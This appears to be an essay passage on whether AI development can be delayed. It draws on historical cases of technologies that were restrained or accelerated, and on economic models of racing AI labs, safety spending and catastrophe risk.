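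Dafoe's favorite example is Japan. The Tokugawa rulers brought gunmaking under central control, and by his account the country largely gave up firearms for about two centuries, though historians dispute how far it did. Then Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships in 1853, and within fifteen years Japan had overthrown its old government and begun to industrialize. Dafoe concludes that the choice lasted only as long as Western powers left Japan alone. That is fair, but two hundred years is a very long delay by the standards of AI policy. A rival with better weapons ended it, and today's AI labs have rivals a few months behind them.

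Dafoe's mechanism also needs at least one group to go ahead, because otherwise nobody is under pressure to copy anyone. Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test of whether people can control a technology, since nothing else can replace them, and emphasize that many countries built them anyway. But in 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them within about a decade, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Dozens of countries with the money and physicists to build nuclear weapons have chosen not to, partly because allies protected them and partly because the material for a bomb is hard to make. Nuclear weapons still exist, so this history is better evidence that a technology can be limited than that it can be abolished.

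Some critics of Mechanize object that the ability to cooperate isn't fixed, and that countries could build better institutions to steer technology in ways that were impossible before. That may well be true over a century, but such institutions usually take decades to build, and several heads of AI labs expect AGI within a few years.

### Order and form

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago attacks the claim about order and form. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of draft animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody built anything so complex again until the fourteenth century AD. In *No True Scotland*, Maas takes premodern cases like these as a sign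 that technology has more workable paths than people assume.

One could reply that the wheel did eventually come to Mexico, and that the exceptions weren't important enough. Drago calls this unfalsifiable, because any technology that a society ignored can be declared unimportant afterward. He has a point, since the Mechanize founders don't say how quick or overwhelming an advantage must be. But people can often estimate an advantage beforehand. They can already see, for example, that an AI able to do most office work would be worth more to its owner than a wheelbarrow.

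His better example is renewable energy. Governments subsidized wind and solar power for decades while coal was cheaper, manufacturers learned from experience, and prices fell until many places no longer needed the subsidies. Drago says renewables produce close to half of electricity, though the worldwide share is nearer a third. Either way, buyers willing to pay extra made a cleaner technology competitive sooner than the market would have.

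Dafoe agrees that the order of inventions can matter. In principle, he says, somebody could have invented the seat belt before the car. But he doubts that people can reliably choose the order, because they would have to spot two promising paths that others aren't already pursuing and foresee where each one leads. This is a serious objection to redesigning the future of computing from scratch. It is a weaker objection to moving a lab's chips from capability research to safety research, because both kinds of work already exist and people can see why safety research might need to come first without predicting a whole family of inventions.

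In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller accepts much of the Mechanize view of history but rejects its conclusion. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose control of America, Canada and India eventually. But America fought a war, Canada gained its independence gradually, and in India the end of British rule displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. Two paths to automation could likewise produce equally capable machines but differ greatly in who controls them and how many people get hurt. Barnett and colleagues make a reasonable case that robots which clean a thousand rooms by themselves will outcompete tools that need a person in every room, but this doesn't settle whether the robots will be safe or who will own them.

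### Could AI have come earlier or later?

Drago argues that AI came early because of choices people made. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of keeping it secret. Donors who expected no return promised OpenAI a billion dollars. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, although most of its staff did not expect a hit, and the investment boom followed. He thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer.

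Dafoe would put the difference lower. He points out that some of the central ideas behind neural networks existed long before they were useful, because they needed cheap computing. Once computing was cheap enough, any doctoral student could have tried them, so the breakthroughs could hardly have come much earlier or much later. Barnett and colleagues make a similar argument about GPT-4. They infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it existed by about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

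An invention can become possible long before anyone makes it. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to a passage by Potter in (Roughly) Daily. Potter suspects that such delays are common.

Cheaper chips alone can't explain the recent speed, however. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing a dollar buys for AI grows by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would have to wait almost nine years to afford a training run ten times larger. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which gives the same increase in about a year and a half. Most of the difference comes from companies spending more. Better algorithms would have brought some progress even on a fixed budget, so these figures don't translate directly into a date for AGI. But if investors had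 taken a few years longer to believe in AI, the models of 2026 would probably have arrived years later. Drago's "decades" seems too high, because the money would have come eventually.

The evidence for inevitability is therefore fairly good on whether powerful AI arrives and much weaker on when.

### Technologies that people slowed or refused

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others.

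Nuclear power is probably the best-known example of a technology held back by choice. Reactors produced about 17 percent of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and produce about 9 percent now. Opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors and shut the last three in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, such decisions have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and led to thousands of deaths a year, and American safety rules have made plants ten times as expensive to build. The sums are rough, and the group's own catalog, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives $1 billion to $10 billion a year. France began building dozens of reactors in the 1970s and soon got about three-quarters of its electricity from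 them. The physics was the same in France and Germany, so politics made much of the difference.

Barnett and colleagues reply that a country can easily give up reactors when it has coal and gas. They're right, and Dafoe made a similar point in 2018, in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. He said nuclear energy was useful but not crucial, whereas AI could transform every part of the economy. A country would find it much harder to give up AI than reactors. But under pacing, a business waiting a year for a better model can use its current one as a substitute.

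The nuclear case also shows how limits on use can slow invention. Until around 1970, each doubling of total reactor capacity made new plants cheaper by a steady fraction. Then construction slowed, and engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply and safely. AI labs can learn a lot by using their own models, so similar limits would probably reduce their learning less and affect them mainly through lost revenue.

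People have refused human cloning even more completely. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2017, yet nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human, and many countries ban human cloning. Barnett and colleagues concede that this is a counterexample, but they say it proves little, because a cloned genius would take decades to give anyone an advantage and the technique has existed for only one generation. That seems to explain why the temptation was weak, but a generation is far longer than any delay that Amodei or Hassabis has asked for.

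Scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to edit the genes of human embryos in ways that would pass to their descendants, and dozens of countries prohibited it. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway and that twin girls had been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. One person with a modest laboratory could break the rule in secret, although few clinics were quick to follow him. Training a frontier model is harder to hide because it takes a very large data center and many employees, but a single employee could carry away a copy of a finished model.

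A country that banned the training of frontier models would do little to slow AI development worldwide, just as Europe's refusal to grow most genetically modified crops did little to slow their spread elsewhere. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, and the only one its farmers grow commercially is a pest-resistant maize from 1998, chiefly in Spain. More than half of the member countries opted out of growing that maize in 2015. Farmers elsewhere plant about 200 million hectares of modified crops. Europe limited the effects of its refusal by continuing to import modified soybeans for animal feed, and a country that banned training could import AI services in the same way.

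Supersonic airliners are weaker evidence than they seem that deliberate choices can stop a technology, because they also sold poorly. The United States Senate voted 51 to 46 in March 1971 against further money for Boeing's supersonic plane, and in 1973 regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. But Pan Am and TWA had already dropped their options to buy Concorde, the British and French plane, in January 1973, because it burned too much fuel and carried too few passengers. Only fourteen Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003. The ban may have discouraged anyone from building a better plane, which is perhaps why President Trump ordered the ban repealed in 2025. Unlike supersonic airliners, AI has sold well so far.

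The closest precedent for a temporary slowdown comes from biology. In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and in June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work in the United States, issued rules. Most of the research then resumed, and in 1982 American regulators approved insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause worked among a fairly small group of scientists who knew one another, depended on the same funders and had almost no products to sell. AI researchers in 2026 resemble those biologists in being a fairly small group who know one another, but much less in sharing funders or having almost no products to sell.

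AI Impacts found that scientists can also slow a field by declining to study it. Climate researchers long avoided geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by methods such as spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. Such a taboo works best before people have built careers on a subject, so it is too late for one to work that way in AI.

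### Technologies that people hastened

War has moved some inventions forward by years. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 after spending about $2 billion. German physicists also knew of the discovery but had no comparable program, and they never built a bomb. The Soviet Union, which had stolen American designs, tested its first bomb in 1949.

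Penicillin also shows that the scientific prerequisites for a technology can exist for years without leading to its development. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but for a decade hardly anyone tried to make a drug of it. Then the American government organized companies and laboratories to produce it for soldiers, and output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

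Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the government's wartime research office in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). The office spent ten to a hundred times as much on research as the government had before the war. Gross and Sampat found that places and fields with more wartime contracts produced more patents for decades afterward, mostly because private companies kept investing there. Because the study compares places and fields with one another, part of the effect may be invention that moved from one to another. The study is good evidence that public money can change the direction of invention, but weaker evidence that it can speed up invention overall.

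The Covid-19 vaccines are a more recent case. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2 of that year. The previous record was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s. Researchers had already spent decades on the methods behind the Covid-19 vaccines. Governments saved time mainly by removing the waits between steps. The United States paid manufacturers to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies ran stages of testing in parallel.

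Even then, officials refused to speed things up with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But an ethics board takes the blame if a volunteer dies and gets little credit for lives saved by speed, so its members have good reason to refuse to approve these trials.

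A government that wanted to speed up AI could contribute less than governments did with penicillin or vaccines. Investors already pay for chips in advance, as the American government did for vaccine doses, so a government could help mainly by shortening the wait for permits and power lines.

### How AI compares

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is whether anyone had a strong incentive to go ahead. Nuclear power makes the air cleaner for everybody, but the utility can't charge them for it. Pfizer might not have sold many more doses by finishing a month earlier. An AI lab, by contrast, can charge for much of what its models do, and it loses customers if a rival's model is better. This makes restraint harder for AI than for most of the technologies above. Nuclear weapons are the closest match.

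Chips are easier to control because they depend on few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a handful of firms supply the rest of the critical parts. Nuclear inspectors benefit from a similar bottleneck, since few organizations can enrich uranium. But the chip bottleneck weakens over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take 12,500 in two years. Controlling chips could delay any particular capability, but probably by less and less as time passes.

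Outsiders can also see a large data center, much as they can see a reactor under construction. But they can't easily tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or updating a search engine, as AI Impacts points out. When buildings look alike from outside, a country can secretly break a treaty, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a huge biological weapons program after agreeing to ban such weapons.

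A failure to limit AI might also matter more than a failure to limit nuclear power. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two plants are roughly twice as bad as one, so a policy that prevents half of them does half the good. But a single AI system might be dangerous to everyone. In that case, a limit on AI could hold as well as the one on nuclear weapons, which has had nine exceptions in eighty years, and still not be good enough.

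## Do competing companies go faster than they would if they decided together?

If people can delay AI by years, it matters whether the labs are already going faster than they would choose to go as a group. Hassabis and Amodei have both said they would prefer a slower pace, but an executive risks little by saying so. A better reason to think the labs are going faster comes from economists' work around 1980 on companies racing to patent the same invention.

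### Patent races

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models several identical firms trying to invent the same thing. A firm that spends more has a higher chance of success at any moment, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward.

Suppose two firms compete. One succeeds at a rate of *h* per year, its rival at a rate of *a*, and both discount future money at a rate of *r*. On Loury's assumptions, the first firm can expect a fraction *h*/(*a* + *h* + *r*) of the prize, and the two together can expect (*a* + *h*)/(*a* + *h* + *r*). If the first firm raises *h* a little, its own expected reward grows in proportion to *a* + *r*, but the joint reward grows only in proportion to *r*. With *a* at 50 percent and *r* at 5 percent, the first firm gains eleven dollars for every dollar the pair gains, and the other ten come from the rival's expected reward. The rival has the same incentive,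 so both overspend on speed and neither gets ahead.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, attribute the waste to the fact that society cares only that somebody solves a problem, while each researcher wants to be the one who does. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, concluded that a market "may entail excessively fast research". The qualification matters because Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the winner collects everything the invention is worth to society, whereas real inventors collect only part of it, which makes them slower than they should be. The theory therefore gives good support to the claim that rivals go faster than they would choose together, but much weaker support to the claim that they go too fast for everyone else.

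Some of the theory's other results depend on its assumptions. Loury assumed that firms pay everything up front, and found that each spends less as more firms join, although the invention still arrives sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that firms pay as they go until one wins, and found that each spends more as rivals join. Loury's conclusion that each firm invests too much holds under both assumptions.

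Whether competing companies go faster than they would together depends on how much the loser gets. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (2012) considers races in which the loser also earns something, for instance by imitating the winner, and treats the winner-takes-all assumption as critical to the finding that competitors overinvest. In AI so far, coming second has paid fairly well, as Anthropic's rise from behind OpenAI suggests. But a lab might expect second place to be worth less in the last stretch, because a company whose AI does its research could pull away from everyone else.

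### A race that uses up safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the first formal model of an AI race, in which teams gain speed by skimping on safety. Each of *n* teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity (*e*) measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

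Suppose that no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so the teams settle on *s* = μ/(*en*), or on full safety if μ/(*en*) is more than 1.

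With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose one fifth, which raises the chance to 80 percent. If *e* is one half, so that the two teams mind losing half as much, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

Since all the teams cut safety by the same amount, the most skilled team still wins, as it would have if everyone had been careful. The race only raises the chance of disaster, so teams that decided together would choose full safety.

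Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. In the same example, the formulas give a risk of two thirds instead of one half when two teams know their own skill, or each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble.

The teams in this model give up safety to get ahead, which explains why rivals would be less careful than they would like. But the model has no timeline, so it can't be used to estimate how many months faster they would go.

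### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds dates with a model of the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive work. Three labs each decide what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, serving customers takes the rest, and compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

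Catastrophe can come from using a dangerous model, which adds risk every month, or from training a stronger model that nobody understands yet, which adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the danger at each later level of capability by almost two thirds. As in Gan's earlier paper on compute, delay reduces the total danger only if the extra knowledge lowers risk more than the longer exposure raises it.

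Gan calls the net effect the value of a month, *V*. It is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate summed over the whole takeoff period. The formula is *V* = *H*′(*x*)/τ(*x*), where *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research, *H*′ is the hazard that a little more research adds, and τ is the number of months it saves. If *V* is 8.3 percent when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, one extra month of delay lowers that chance to about 73 percent.

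In the baseline, *V* is high when labs are racing and falls as they slow down, because each extra month of delay removes less danger than the one before. Labs therefore keep slowing until *V* has dropped to what they lose by delaying another month.

If the labs decide together, the only downside of a month's delay is the wait. One of them will still win the prize for commercial leadership, and slowing everybody equally doesn't change each lab's odds of winning it. With a discount rate of *r* per month, they slow down until *V* = *r*.

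A lab has more to gain from speed when it decides alone than when labs decide together. Suppose *N* labs are exactly level and one of them considers arriving a month earlier.

1. Only its own models become more dangerous. They account for 1/*N* of the industry's hazard, so the hazard that everyone faces rises by *V*/*N*.
2. The lab gets its money a month sooner, which is worth *r*.
3. Its odds improve. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against any one rival by *e*<sup>κ</sup> (here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718), which raises its chance of winning by about κ(*N* − 1)/*N*². As a fraction of all that the lab expects to earn, this is worth κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain.

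The lab stops speeding up when the hazard equals the gains, so *V*/*N* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives the condition for racing labs:

*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

For the baseline, Gan assumes three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With that κ, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all are level. The first term is then 0.75 percent and the second 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. Labs acting together would accept another month of delay if it cut the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percent, while a racing lab would accept it only if the cut were 33 times as large.

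| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is nearly a pause at first. But compute keeps doubling, and after 69 months a lab has almost 3,000 times as much as it started with, so even 0.06 percent is more than its entire original stock. Under this rule, labs mostly wait for chips to accumulate while safety research continues. Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but companies might not keep buying chips at that rate for almost six years if the models hardly improved. If that growth slowed, the same rule would delay AI even longer.

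The early months of delay reduce risk the most. A 12-month delay is less than a quarter as long as the one under the full rule, but it removes 28 of the 69 percentage points of risk.

### The prize and the shared danger

Racing labs go faster than they would if they decided together because they compete for a prize and because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. How much of the extra risk comes from each cause depends on which one is removed first.

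If speed no longer affects who gets the prize, risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the risk under the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the labs stop at *V* = *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, or 2.75 percent a month, and the risk is 33 percent. Ending the effect of speed on who gets the prize after that closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger behaves as if every reward for speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

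Nobody has measured how strongly the market rewards a head start, and all these percentages depend on it. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ, the strength of that reward, so that the model produced this result. Impatience and the shared danger explain only 0.75 of the required 8.3 percent, so competition for the prize has to explain the rest. That inference is fair if the labs believe the risk is 75 percent and respond to it rationally. If they think the risk is much smaller, a much smaller prize would make them go just as fast.

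### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027". Gan also takes from it the figure that determines how well safety research works, a drop in risk from 75 to 40 percent when outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan treats that drop as the result of a 12-month pause. Gan assumed the other inputs, including the size of the prize and the split of compute. The table therefore shows what follows from a scenario, and the 69 months is not a forecast.

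Lower risk shrinks the difference between racing and deciding together. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, so the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69. The prize accounts for 69 percent of this smaller gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the shared danger explain the assumed speed in the model without a prize.

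Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate of catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should make them lower. The value of a month at racing speed is 0.63 percent if the risk is 10 percent, and 0.31 percent if it is 5 percent. Both are above 0.25 percent, so even labs that are fairly relaxed about the risk would slow down somewhat if they decided together. The value of a month shrinks in proportion to the cumulative hazard, so this reason to slow down disappears once the risk falls to about 4 percent. Loury's reason would remain, because the labs would still be spending money to take the same prize from each other.

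A shorter takeoff makes labs race harder. Packing the same danger into fewer months makes each month with a dangerous model riskier, so labs have more reason to get through quickly. When the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months at the assumed speed, no value of κ makes labs settle on spending half their compute on research. If κ stays at 0.075, they put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most they can, when the baseline takeoff is 9 or 12 months, but only 33 percent when it is 36 months. A shared rule still stretches the period to more than five years in all these cases.

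The most important assumption is probably that safety researchers learn steadily over time. If they learn nothing, *V* is negative at every speed. Delay then only prolongs the danger, and labs wouldn't slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule. People who think safety research needs access to the most advanced models would put much less weight on the 69 months than people who think it needs time.

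Like the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, the labs in Gan's model ignore nearly everyone else. Each lab cares about what it will own at the end if no catastrophe happens. It doesn't count sales along the way, benefits to customers, or the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry.

Leaving out sales also produces some strange results. With four labs, each spends 95 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety, and none on serving customers. No real lab could do that for long, because sales help pay for the chips.

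The same omission affects the model's results on safety requirements. If every lab had to give 25 percent of its compute to safety, racing labs would put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety share would bring it down to 4 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to lower the risk without slowing the race. It is doubtful that labs with customers to serve would offset a safety requirement as much as the model predicts, but some offset makes sense because people tend to take more risks when they are better protected.

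### Does it matter how many labs there are?

In Gan's baseline, the number of labs matters a lot. A racing lab will delay by a month only if that cuts the hazard by at least 5.0 percent when there are two labs, 8.3 percent when there are three and 10.6 percent when there are four. Two labs spend 11 percent of their compute on capability research and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four or five labs face an 81 percent chance.

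Part of this comes from how the calculation divides the hazard among labs. The baseline keeps the industry's total hazard at any given speed the same however many labs there are, so each lab in a larger group accounts for less of it. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, research shares can fall as labs join. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan computed, from one lab to five, because there are more labs that could cause harm.

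Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Gan assumes that each new lab has its own compute, whereas they assume that the whole industry has a fixed pool of resources, which firms divide between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. The conclusion is more believable because the two models reach it from opposite assumptions about resources, although both assume that arriving first is worth a great deal.

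They also find that in a large enough market, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. This would explain how an executive can sincerely warn about AI and build it anyway.

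*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if a catastrophe harms every player equally no matter who causes it, the harm doesn't affect any player's decision about when to deploy, so greater danger doesn't slow the race. In Gan's model, greater danger slows the race a little, because a lab that holds back removes its own share of the danger. The two differ on whether a lab believes its own restraint makes the world safer, and a lab that expects a rival to cause the same disaster a month later has little reason to believe that.

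In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on danger also depends on the number of firms. When there are few, they put enough of the extra resources into safety that the danger falls, but it rises when there are many. A limit on chips could therefore increase the danger if only two or three companies were in the race.

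### If every lab published everything

Gan finds that open source, in an ideal form, would slow the labs to exactly the pace that a common rule would set. People who want AI to slow down usually worry about open source, though, because it gives more developers access to good models.

If every lab publishes each capability finding immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. A discovery then moves a lab's rivals forward as much as the lab itself, so the lab gains no advantage in the contest for the prize. Its research also makes the shared frontier more dangerous, so it can no longer treat two thirds of the danger as somebody else's. Both reasons for racing disappear, and the labs stop at *V* = *r*.

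Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. Releases come after a delay, so the publisher keeps a head start for a while. Labs also keep some research private, and they have a reason to speed that part up. Finally, published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out, and this is a particular problem for a government that wants to slow its own labs without helping those in other countries.

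Companies buy chips partly because they hope to have something others don't. If they had to publish everything, they might buy fewer, which would slow AI down for a reason outside the model.

### When rivals wait for each other

Competition doesn't always make companies faster. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release an AI system now or test it privately and release it later. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, but the system may be unsafe, and the release reveals whether it is. Because the two systems are built in similar ways, each firm can learn something about its own from the other's experience.

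If private tests are accurate, the firms have nothing to learn from each other, and the race for market share can push both to release too early. If the tests are poor and the systems are very similar, each firm would rather let the other go first, so they can release later than they would if they shared their profits. In a typical case, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late as the chance that the technology is unsafe rises. At very high risk, they wait whether or not they compete.

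This is a real exception, but it applies to releasing a product. A lab can see how well a rival's chatbot works for customers, but it learns much less from a model the rival is still training in secret. Most of the danger in Gan's model comes from developing and keeping powerful AI systems, whether or not anyone sells them.

### If only one lab holds back

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common-rule research share of 0.06 percent and the other two are free to choose their own, those two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint by one lab achieves about the same fraction of what a common rule of the same strength would. If one lab alone cuts its research share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all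 three did.

Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points would still be an extraordinary achievement for one company, but that company would be worse off for it. Under Gan's formulas, the restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of the prize drops from one in three to about 1 percent. Its expected payoff falls by roughly a fifth even though a catastrophe is less likely, while each rival's payoff about doubles. If all three labs had held back, each one's payoff would have more than tripled.

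UChicago Harris gives a more hopeful account of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which one firm's convincing commitment to move more carefully should lead its competitors to slow down too, and everyone can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small amount of restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times as large as what each lab would own without it, where *N* is the number of labs, and by speeding up if it is smaller. With three labs the threshold is three, and Gan's baseline prize is exactly three times as large, so rivals ignore a small step and respond only to a big one. Nobody knows the size of the real prize, so theory alone can't establish whether one lab's restraint would lead its rivals to slow down or speed up.

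The labs in Gan's model also choose a speed once and keep it for the whole takeoff. A voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace would then fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Real companies can watch one another and change course, which might let each hold back for as long as the others do.

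## Can the companies slow down without being forced to?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out the conditions under which two firms that care only about profit would each hold back for as long as the other does, without an agreement.

### When self-interest is enough

Each firm in the model chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (as fast as it can go). Safety, meaning both research on controlling AI and society's readiness for it, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. A catastrophe cannot happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, one can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α when it advances at full speed and shrinks at a smaller rate β when its rival advances at full speed.

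Racing means going at full speed forever. Under pacing, the leading firm waits for safety and its rival to catch up, and then both firms advance exactly as fast as safety does.

Suppose the two firms are level and right at the safety line, and that crossing it brings a constant hazard rate λ. Their profits grow at α − β if they race and at *g*(α − β) if they pace. Racing therefore raises their growth rate by (1 − *g*)(α − β) and their hazard rate by λ. If λ is smaller than the gain in growth, pacing can't last, because either firm does better by racing.

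Suppose that one firm is slightly ahead and its rival will race whatever the leader does. If the leader drops to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth and avoids λ for as long as its lead lasts. When λ is larger than (1 − *g*)α, the leader does better by slowing down, even though its rival keeps racing.

As a made-up example, let α be 20 percent a year, β 10 percent and *g* one half. Below a hazard of 5 percent a year, the firms race. Above 10 percent, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Between 5 and 10 percent, either can happen. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader keeps racing even though slowing down while its rival races would leave it only about 1.5 percent worse off.

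Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a firm then gives up less by moving only as fast as safety research allows. If *g* rises to 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 2 and 4 percent. This result is more hopeful than Gan's, in which labs respond to more safety work by racing harder.

But pacing works only if safety doesn't start too far behind. Suppose the hazard is 12 percent, above both original cutoffs, and the discount rate is 15 percent. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, two evenly matched firms still race forever if safety would need more than about four years of pause to catch up. This is because they would face the danger throughout the pause, and they would rather face it while growing.

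The cutoffs also rise with the profits at stake. If racing made profits grow 4.7-fold a year, as the frontier companies' revenue did in 2025, and developing AI safely meant going half as fast, slowing down would be in a company's interest only if racing carried a chance of catastrophe above 54 percent a year. That figure is only a rough guide, since the model assumes that profits keep growing at the same rate forever. But it suggests that labs in a boom need to be very frightened before self-interest alone slows them down.

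### What rivals can see, and whom they trust

Labs use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm that secretly goes at full speed during the lag builds a lead that its rival can never close, so the threat that the rival will race in response deters it less. Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is only just large enough to justify restraint. With the original rates, a 5.5 percent hazard supports pacing only if the lag is shorter than about a year, while a 7 percent hazard supports it even with a lag of almost five years.

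Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, considers firms that can stop only once and can't start again. When one stops, its rival finds out after a random delay. The delay matters surprisingly little in the paper's main numerical example, where racing forever can sustain itself only if the news takes, on average, fifteen times as long to arrive as the catastrophe would.

Distrust is a worse problem. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. If news of a stop takes, on average, twice as long to arrive as the catastrophe does, their formulas give three zones, depending on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational.

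| Chance that the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race until the catastrophe |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may all stop at once, or never stop |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms probably stop, and the more they trust each other the likelier it is |

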